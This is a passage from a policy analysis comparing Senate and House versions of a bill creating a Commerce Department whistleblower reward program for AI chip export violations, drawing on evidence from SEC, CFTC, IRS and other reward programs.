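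The $1 million threshold applies to the fine BIS imposes, not the amount it collects. An informant would qualify if BIS imposed a $5 million fine and collected only $500,000, but the award would be a share of the $500,000. A fine of exactly $1 million, like Teledyne FLIR's, wouldn't count.

The threshold could also distort settlements. If BIS fined a company $1 million, it would owe no award and the full amount would go to the Fund. If it fined the company $1.1 million, it would owe an award of at least $110,000, leaving no more than $990,000 for the Fund. With a 30 percent award, the fine would have to exceed about $1.43 million for the Fund to receive more than it would from a $1 million fine. BIS might not act on this incentive, but an informant whose case settled for exactly $1 million could reasonably wonder whether it had.

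Supporters have said little about the reason for the threshold. FDD Action (2026) mentioned it when endorsing the bill the day before the committee vote, but didn't explain it. The threshold is most likely meant to steer informants toward large cases. It would do less to limit BIS's workload, because the bureau would still have to assess every report within 60 days, regardless of the potential fine.

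The House text's provision on related actions fills a gap in the Senate text. If a tip led to a BIS fine and the Justice Department used the same information to win a fine under the general smuggling law, BIS could reward the informant for both. But the House text sets no percentage for awards on related actions and sends no money from those actions to the Fund, so BIS would have to pay these awards out of its own fines.

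Neither text would pay whistleblowers for forfeitures. The House text would reward information leading to a forfeiture only if it "results in net proceeds" to the Fund, but the text provides for depositing only fines there.

The rule on original sources would make it safer to raise a problem at work first. For example, an accountant's information could still count as original even if the company disclosed it to BIS before the accountant did. Dividing awards by contribution is also fairer than an equal split, and it would give informants less reason to keep a helpful colleague out of a joint report.

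### Employees, rules and the Fund

The House text forbids employers to impede anyone from contacting the Commerce Department about a possible violation. For example, a distributor could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop an engineer from calling BIS. But only people who allege "discharge or other discrimination" could sue. If the agreement only scared the engineer into silence, BIS would have to enforce the ban itself, and it might never hear of the case.

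In remarks quoted by ExecutiveGov, Kean argued that "robust protections and meaningful financial incentives" would strengthen enforcement and prevent violations. His argument fits the House text's mandatory awards and wider protection, but doesn't explain why the bill drops the oath or the Entity List exclusion. One argument for paying people on that list is that a listed broker may know the smuggling routes well, but the US government would be sending money to someone it considers a security risk.

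The power to issue rules could help with terms that both texts leave undefined, such as "credible" and "formal investigation". BIS already writes regulations under ECRA and may not need separate permission, but an express power would reduce doubt about its authority and might encourage it to define these terms before the first disputes.

The Fund's $100 million reserve would let BIS save money from good years for bad ones. If the Fund had $20 million left each year after awards and program costs, the reserve would take five years to fill. The money would otherwise go to the Treasury, so the reserve might bother members who liked the bill because it cost taxpayers little. The House text also lacks the Senate's clause requiring BIS to cover early expenses from its regular budget, though BIS would presumably have to do so anyway.

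The House text's later start date for the program means people might file reports before BIS has procedures for deciding on awards. Both texts require the portal to open within 120 days of enactment. If the House text became law on 31 December 2026, the portal would have to open by 30 April 2027, but BIS could wait until 29 June to establish the program.

### Three cases under both texts

Suppose BIS fines a distributor $900,000 over servers sent to China, and the distributor pays in full. Under the Senate text, the employee who reported it could receive $90,000 to $270,000, or nothing if BIS chose not to make an award. Under the House text, the employee would receive nothing for that fine, because the text authorizes awards only above the threshold. The $900,000 would still go into the Fund. The employee could receive an award only if the same information led to a larger fine, such as a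 criminal fine of $2 million under ECRA.

The Senate text is better for this employee only because it lets BIS choose to pay more. If the fine had been $9 million, the House text would have guaranteed the employee $900,000, while the Senate text would still have let BIS refuse to pay.

In the second case, a salesperson in Texas tells a manager that a customer is forwarding servers to Shenzhen, and the company fires the salesperson the next day, before the salesperson has contacted BIS. Under the Senate text, a court would probably reject a retaliation claim, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Digital Realty*. The House text prevents that result because its protections apply "regardless of whether" the person has reported to the Secretary or ever does.

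The salesperson would still have to prove that the complaint caused the dismissal, and an employment contract might send the claim to arbitration under either text. The House text would not clearly help someone who made the same complaint to a manager in Penang, because it doesn't extend the ban on retaliation to work abroad. For employees in the United States, protection for internal complaints is probably the most important difference, because people often tell a supervisor before they think of calling a government agency.

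In the third case, a shipment leaves in June 2024. An accountant reports it in July 2027, after the bill has become law, and BIS fines the exporter $10 million. The House text expressly allows an award, which would be $1 million to $3 million if the exporter pays in full. The Senate text doesn't mention earlier violations. It probably allows an award too, because its award clause sets no date for the violation and paying an informant for new information doesn't punish the exporter retroactively.

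The accountant would do better to report soon. The government generally has five years to seek a civil fine, so the deadline would be June 2029. The day the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 6322, it also voted 44 to 0 for H.R. 8202, which would extend the limit to ten years for export control violations. If that bill became law and covered past shipments, BIS would have until 2034. The time limit matters for a chip smuggling reward program because much of the known smuggling took place in 2024 and 2025.

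If the accountant had instead called the BIS hotline in 2025, the House text would rule out an award because the report came before enactment. The Senate text is less clear on this point, but an ordinary call would not have met its oath requirement, and a sworn statement made later might contain nothing new to BIS.

### Three ways to reach a single text

The quickest route is for the House to pass S. 1473 unchanged, probably under suspension of the rules. That procedure prohibits floor amendments (CBO, 2023), so members could not revisit the differences between the two texts during debate.

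If Congress passed the Senate text, BIS could still adopt parts of the House version as policy. It could pay an award whenever a fine exceeded $1 million, state that it would accept reports about older violations, and treat employees as the original source when their company discloses what they found. But a future administration could reverse these policies, and informants would have to trust that they would last through a case, which can take years.

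BIS could not give employees who report only internally a right to sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried something similar in a Dodd-Frank rule, but the Supreme Court refused to defer to the rule in *Digital Realty* because the statute's definition of a whistleblower was clear. The $100 million reserve would also need legislation, and a ban on impeding contact with Commerce might too.

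The House could therefore amend S. 1473 and return it to the Senate. Floor amendments are banned under suspension of the rules, but the motion to suspend can itself include an amendment. The Senate could then accept the change, propose another or let the bill die. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in May, and accepting the change quickly would require unanimous consent again, so one senator who disliked mandatory awards could block it.

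Congress has used such exchanges for much larger measures. The Congressional Record (2022) shows the House preparing to accept the third in a series of amendments that the two chambers had traded over H.R. 4346, which became the CHIPS and Science Act. But leaders in both chambers wanted that bill enough to give it floor time. Any exchange over the whistleblower bill would have to be completed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

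A short amendment adding only the paragraph that protects internal reporters would have a better chance of passing than the full House text. It would fix the Senate text's most serious gap for employees without changing awards or the budget. If the chambers also wanted to compromise on awards, they could require payment for fines above $1 million and make it optional below that. The employee in the $900,000 case could then still receive an award, and informants in large cases would know that BIS had to pay.

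The third route is the defense bill, whose final text was still under negotiation in early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version the House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. When the full Senate hasn't passed its own version, leaders usually negotiate a new text informally and bring it to a vote in both chambers. They could insert either version of the whistleblower program or combine the two.

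The Senate has already passed S. 1473, so using that text in negotiations is less likely to draw a new objection. The House text would need little redrafting because Kean wrote it as a subtitle of the defense bill. Negotiators could also correct the mistakes in either text, such as the missing award for forfeitures.

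## What other whistleblower reward programs have achieved

Both versions of the bill take their 10 to 30 percent formula from American financial regulators, which have paid informants for more than a decade. Two of those regulators and the federal tax agency have together awarded more than $4 billion. Almost all of the evidence on the effects of rewards comes from financial fraud, and very little concerns goods exported under false labels.

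### The closest models

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created whistleblower reward programs at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC regulates derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or wheat. Each agency must pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Only the House text of the chip bill includes the same duty to pay and the same threshold. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally pays 15 to 30 percent.

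| Program | Latest annual figures | Tips or claims | Awards that year | Awards since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Fiscal 2025 | About 27,000 | More than $60 million | More than $2.2 billion by September 2024 |
| CFTC | Fiscal 2025 | 1,697 | $4.6 million | More than $590 million by November 2026 |
| IRS | Fiscal 2024 | 14,926 | $123.5 million | More than $1.4 billion by July 2026 |

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency gave awards to 48 people and turned down 275. Some of those turned down had sent tips that investigators never used, and others had provided information only after an official asked for it. The year before, the agency awarded more than $255 million to 47 people (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). Annual totals vary widely because a few very large awards dominate them. In 2023 the SEC awarded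 $279 million in a single case.

The agency then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* in Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet. By August 2026 it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people in fiscal year 2026. That averages about $3.5 million each, up from $1.25 million the year before, although the outlet calls the average award a historic low. It may have meant the typical award, since one or two large awards can raise the average.

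Another reason future awards may shrink is that informants receive a share of penalties, and penalties have fallen. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024, although more than half of the 2024 total came from one judgment against a cryptocurrency company.

The CFTC is a better guide to how many tips BIS might receive, because it also regulates a specialized trade that most people never deal with. Whistleblowers were involved in about 42 percent of its enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, according to its June 2026 proposed rule, *Whistleblower Award Determination*. Its awards are even more erratic than the SEC's. In fiscal 2025 it granted three applications in two cases, according to Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC’s Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014*. Between July and September 2026, it granted ten awards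 worth more than $150 million, Newsroom America reported.

In November 2026 the CFTC awarded another $11 million to 14 people who helped with a single case. The head of its whistleblower office said they "distinguished themselves from dozens of other witnesses", according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). About a third of the money the agency has awarded since 2014 came in the first eleven months of 2026.

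In fiscal 2024, the IRS paid whistleblowers 26 percent of the $474.7 million it had collected in their cases, according to its *Whistleblower Office Annual Report 2024*. The historical average is 17.7 percent, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Doled Out $123.5 Million to Whistleblowers in FY 2024*.

All three agencies credit informants with large recoveries. The IRS has recovered more than $8 billion with their help since 2007. The CFTC puts the remedies in its whistleblower cases at more than $3.3 billion through 2025, and the SEC's total had reached $6.3 billion by September 2022. These totals don't show how much the agencies would have recovered without informants, because a tip that saved investigators a month of work counts the same as one that revealed a secret fraud.

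The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government. The whistleblower usually keeps 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the Justice Department joins the suit, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Defendants owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025, a record. The department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act that year, mostly from whistleblowers' cases, though defendants had appealed some of the largest judgments.

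Under the False Claims Act, a private plaintiff can continue a suit even if officials choose not to pursue it. S. 1473 would not give informants that power, so they could not take up a case themselves if BIS set their tip aside. But because the government would bring every case, the bill avoids a constitutional dispute over private suits. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private plaintiffs under the False Claims Act exercise powers that belong to properly appointed officials.

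### How long informants wait

Since 2012, the CFTC has taken more than two and a half years on average to grant an award after the deadline for claiming it. That deadline comes after the agency has won its case, so whistleblowers also have to wait through the investigation. The agency worries that the delay could discourage people from reporting.

Much of the delay comes from deciding what percentage to award. CFTC staff weigh several factors, such as how much the informant helped and whether they waited too long to report. A panel of three to five officials makes a preliminary decision, which the informant can contest, and any commissioner can then ask for a full review. Until recently, a claim worth $100,000 went through the same analysis as one worth $100 million.

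In September 2026 the CFTC approved a rule to shorten this process. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the agency will normally pay the full 30 percent, unless the informant took part in the violation, delayed unreasonably or gave little help. The CFTC estimated in its proposal that the rule would cover about 82 percent of successful claims. The SEC has had a similar rule since December 2020 and reported within a year that it was speeding up decisions.

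The SEC often pays awards some time after deciding on them, though its annual report gives no average waiting time. Of the $171 million it paid to whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, $110.3 million was for awards from earlier years, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees.

Waits at the IRS are far longer. The process from claim to payment has typically taken about a decade, because the agency must finish the audit and then wait until the taxpayer can no longer appeal or seek a refund. In fiscal 2024, once every legal requirement was met, the IRS paid its main type of award within 48 days, on average.

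The Senate text sets no procedure for claiming awards, so BIS could adopt the CFTC's shortcut as a policy. The shortcut would cover most of BIS's cases, since few export fines are large enough to produce an award above $5 million.

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a program that pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip about certain kinds of fraud leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction or a fine. Informants can still seek a larger award later. The program mainly targets fraud against health care and government benefits, but the idea would suit smuggling cases in which prosecutors can charge someone who has no money. Although $30,000 is a small sum for an American executive, it could be several years' pay for a warehouse worker in Penang.

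### Programs that may already cover some export violations

The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs the reward program closest to export controls. FinCEN enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks and some other businesses to keep records and report suspicious payments. Congress created the program in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 and added sanctions violations in 2022, but it did not include violations of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Cooley's *FinCEN Proposes New Rules for AML Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, among the laws the program covers.

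According to Aminian's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*, the program also covers the rules on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. Someone could therefore earn an award for reporting an American fund that illegally invests in a Chinese AI company, but generally not for reporting an American distributor that sends the same company smuggled Nvidia servers.

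The destination also affects whether smuggling violates sanctions. Smuggling servers to Iran usually violates sanctions as well as export controls, because the United States bans most trade with Iran. It has no general embargo on China, so diverting servers to Shenzhen often violates only the export controls. The diversion also violates sanctions if the Treasury has frozen the Chinese buyer's property.

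A chip case could also reach FinCEN through a bank. In the case against Greg Lui, $176 million moved by wire. A bank employee who saw managers ignore clear warning signs about such payments could report the bank for violating the Bank Secrecy Act. That law's main duties don't apply to an ordinary server reseller, so a warehouse worker who knew the goods were going to China would have a much weaker claim.

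FinCEN was slow to set up the program. It opened a dedicated portal for tips in February 2026 and proposed a rule on awards on 1 April, more than five years after Congress created the program, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). Under the proposal, FinCEN would pay 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in successful actions by the Treasury or the Justice Department, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. A fine imposed by BIS alone would apparently not qualify.

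The public could comment until 1 June. FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule or paid any award by early December 2026. The program does have a $300 million revolving fund to draw on, according to McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026). FinCEN's slow start suggests that S. 1473's 120-day deadline for BIS to open its program is ambitious.

FinCEN is already looking for informants abroad. In October it published a bulletin in Arabic, Farsi, Hindi, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and Turkish seeking tips about Iranian finance, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Seven Foreign-Language Translations of Iran Whistleblower Bulletin* (2026). BIS could copy this cheaply. Many people who handle smuggled servers probably don't read English-language government websites.

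The Justice Department's Criminal Division started a three-year corporate whistleblower pilot in August 2024. It can pay informants up to 30 percent of the first $100 million that prosecutors obtain through forfeiture and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. The forfeiture must exceed $1 million, and the department can decline to pay even when an informant meets every condition. In May 2025 the department added sanctions offenses and trade, tariff and customs fraud to the pilot's coverage, but it did not name export control violations. The National Security Division, not the Criminal Division, oversees most export control prosecutions. The department does not appear to have announced any award under the pilot.

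A chip informant might qualify for the pilot if prosecutors treated false export papers as trade or customs fraud. The pilot would then offer awards based on forfeitures, which S. 1473 leaves out. For example, if the government obtained $50 million through forfeiture and no fine, the informant could receive up to $15 million under the pilot but nothing under the Senate text. However, the informant would have to rely on an unsettled reading of a temporary policy.

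The SEC's program might apply if a listed company misled investors about illegal exports. For example, an engineer who knew that a server maker's reported growth depended on diverted chips could report that to the SEC. But an award would require proof of securities fraud, and most intermediaries in the known chip cases are private companies.

The False Claims Act offers even less, because exporting a chip without a licence doesn't take money from the government, and courts generally don't treat a fine that an agency has yet to impose as money it is owed. A suit might be possible over unpaid tariffs. Taiwanese-made H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China incur a 25 percent tariff, so an importer who understated their value would be cheating the Treasury.

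The State Department's Rewards for Justice program offers fixed sums, not tied to any fine, for information on terrorism and certain other threats. In 2024 it offered up to $15 million for information about four Chinese nationals accused of sending American electronics to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The US government is therefore willing to pay for tips about illegal exports, but this offer depends on a link to a group it considers terrorist.

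The bill would make the biggest difference in the most common kind of chip case, in which a private company diverts servers to a Chinese buyer who is not under sanctions. Someone with evidence of such a diversion now has no clear claim to an award from any of these programs. The bill would make less difference where a bank, a sanctioned buyer or a listed company is involved, though it would still save informants from having to guess which agency's rules cover their case.

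### Do rewards bring in better information?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees were the first to reveal 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

They then used the health care industry to test whether money mattered. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, so an employee who exposes a fraud can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. This large gap doesn't prove that rewards were the cause, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. For example, a nurse or clerk may notice fraudulent bills more easily than fraudulent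 accounts. The study also covers only frauds that somebody discovered.

In the same study, 82 percent of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde compared government cases with and without a whistleblower between 1978 and 2012. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties were roughly $90 million higher for companies and more than $50 million higher for employees, executives' prison sentences were about two years longer, and officials started proceedings sooner.

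These findings are also correlations. The researchers adjusted for the severity of the misconduct, but whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward when the evidence is already strong. Most of the period studied was also before the SEC's reward program began. The study therefore suggests that insiders help investigators, but it provides little evidence about whether paying them leads more to come forward.

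Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos addressed that question more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Federal appeals court decisions had made False Claims Act suits more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others, so the researchers could compare the results. Where the expected reward rose, people filed more suits. The Justice Department also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled.

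This is stronger evidence of a causal effect, because employees had no control over which court's rulings applied to them. It is also relevant to the concern that bigger rewards attract worse tips, because the share of suits that the government joined should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly worthless.

Protection seems to matter as well. In another 2021 study, *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees reported more workplace safety violations when American states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. No reward was involved, so the finding supports the bill's retaliation rules more than its awards. It also suggests that a worker abroad, whom those rules probably don't protect, would need a larger or more certain reward to take the same risk.

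In 2014 Britain's main financial regulators reviewed the American programs for Parliament and reported no empirical evidence that payments increased the number or quality of disclosures. Much of the best research was published after that review. A 2024 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, concluded that rewards encourage whistleblowing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

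### Do rewards deter violations?

Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to commit. The SEC's program also applied to every listed company at once, which left researchers no obvious group for comparison.

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the new federal program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at companies not already covered by state false claims laws. They compared these companies with ones whose shares were owned by public pension funds in states that had such laws before 2010. Employees of the second group could already hope for a reward for reporting fraud that cost the funds money, so the federal program changed less for them.

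This causal estimate depends on the two groups having followed the same trend before the law changed. Dodd-Frank also changed other financial rules, and any that affected the two groups differently could distort the result.

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by the Boston University economist Jetson Leder-Luis, examines whistleblowers' suits over Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The suits had produced $1.9 billion in settlements. Leder-Luis compared spending on the treatments in question with what it would probably have been without the suits, and estimated that they had deterred about $18.9 billion in improper spending. On these figures, the recoveries that agencies advertise could be only a small part of the benefit.

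That study examined successful suits over practices common enough to show up in national spending, so an average tip would achieve much less. The suits also deterred hospitals and companies that wanted to keep billing Medicare for years.

No published study appears to have studied whistleblower rewards in export control enforcement. The closest evidence shows that larger rewards can bring forward more good cases, and that established American companies behave better when their employees can be paid for reporting them.

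### Weak tips, repeat filers and lawyers

The most obvious criticism of reward programs is that they attract many poor tips. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in fiscal 2025. The same two sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, while everyone else together sent around 11,000 in each of those years, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. Tips from everyone else rose by about a third in 2025, to roughly 15,000.

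The SEC can cope with this because it can quickly set aside useless tips and has no 60-day deadline like the one in S. 1473. If two people sent BIS 12,000 reports a year, officials would have to judge the credibility of almost 50 every working day to keep up. Software could help by grouping near-identical reports.

The SEC can bar people who repeatedly claim awards they have no plausible right to, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. This power applies to award claims, which people file after a case has ended, so it saves work for the officials who decide awards but does not reduce the number of tips.

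Awards are also concentrated. A single CFTC award of nearly $200 million in 2021 accounts for about half of all the money the agency had awarded by the end of 2025, so the average award is a misleading guide to what most informants can expect. The CFTC's fund normally stops taking in new money once it holds $100 million, and Congress had to pass a special law in 2021 so that the whistleblower office could keep operating while such a large award was pending. The House text's $100 million reserve could run into the same problem after one fine the size of Seagate's, which could bring an award of up to $90 million.

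Lawyers usually take a good part of the award as their fee, and SEC informants who want to stay anonymous must have a lawyer. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), the law professor Alexander Platt used government records to show that a small group of lawyers who bring many cases, including some former SEC officials, won a disproportionate share of the awards for their clients. He argued that the SEC had in effect handed some of the work of sorting tips to a private industry with little oversight.

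One could reply that these lawyers do useful work. A lawyer paid only out of an award has good reason to turn away clients with weak stories, and a former official knows what evidence investigators need. But the same incentive would lead lawyers to prefer tips about rich companies. An accountant with proof against a shell company in Malaysia might struggle to find a lawyer who would take the case without an upfront fee.

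Other critics complain that agencies pay too little. Stephen Kohn, a prominent whistleblower lawyer, said the CFTC's program was "in crisis" after its meager awards for fiscal 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*. Kohn's firm makes its money from such awards, and the agency's large payments in 2026 suggest that many claims were delayed rather than refused. Still, an informant who saw only the 2025 figures could reasonably have decided that reporting was not worth the risk. The number of tips fell by only 47 that year, but people may take time to notice that an agency is paying less.

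### How much carries over to chip smuggling

The existing programs work best against defendants who can pay and want to stay in business. A hospital chain needs to keep billing Medicare, and a listed company needs access to investors. The nearest equivalents among exporters are companies like Applied Materials and Seagate, which need to keep their export privileges. The evidence on rewards probably applies fairly well to such companies, since their American employees resemble the people in the studies.

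This evidence applies poorly to a reseller that exists for a few months. Dyck and colleagues studied only companies with more than $750 million in assets, and Berger and Lee studied only listed ones. An established company can respond to the threat of informants by training its staff and turning down suspicious customers, but the owner of a shell company is more likely to hire relatives and tell each of them less.

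Financial regulators have some experience with offenders who cannot pay. The CFTC often pursues fraudsters who have already spent their victims' money, and its new rule expressly allows for cases in which staff expect to collect much less than the penalty. In September 2025, the SEC approved an award for an informant who had identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

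Total awards would also be smaller. If whistleblowers contributed to 42 percent of export control penalties, matching their share of the CFTC's actions, awards would total about $550,000 to $1.6 million in a median year. With the $192 million in penalties that BIS reported for fiscal 2025, they would total $8 million to $24 million. Even the higher range is well below what the SEC awards in a poor year, so fewer lawyers would specialize in these cases and fewer potential informants would hear about the program.

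China was among the five foreign countries that sent the SEC the most tips in fiscal 2025, even though informants there face serious legal risks. The SEC may raise an award when a violation has a foreign element, because its staff have more trouble finding evidence abroad without help. The Senate text would let BIS do the same, since it allows the agency to consider how useful the information was.

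The US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships may offer a closer comparison than securities fraud law. It lets courts give informants up to half of the fine. Many of those informants are foreign sailors on foreign-owned ships who photograph a hidden pipe or copy a false logbook. Like the intermediaries in chip cases, their employers may be obscure companies registered in countries whose governments have little interest in helping American prosecutors.

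Those sailors get paid largely because the government can hold the ship in port until its owner posts a bond. A ship is worth far more than the fine, so the owner pays. BIS has similar leverage over a smuggler only while the servers are still in the United States or the money is in an American bank.
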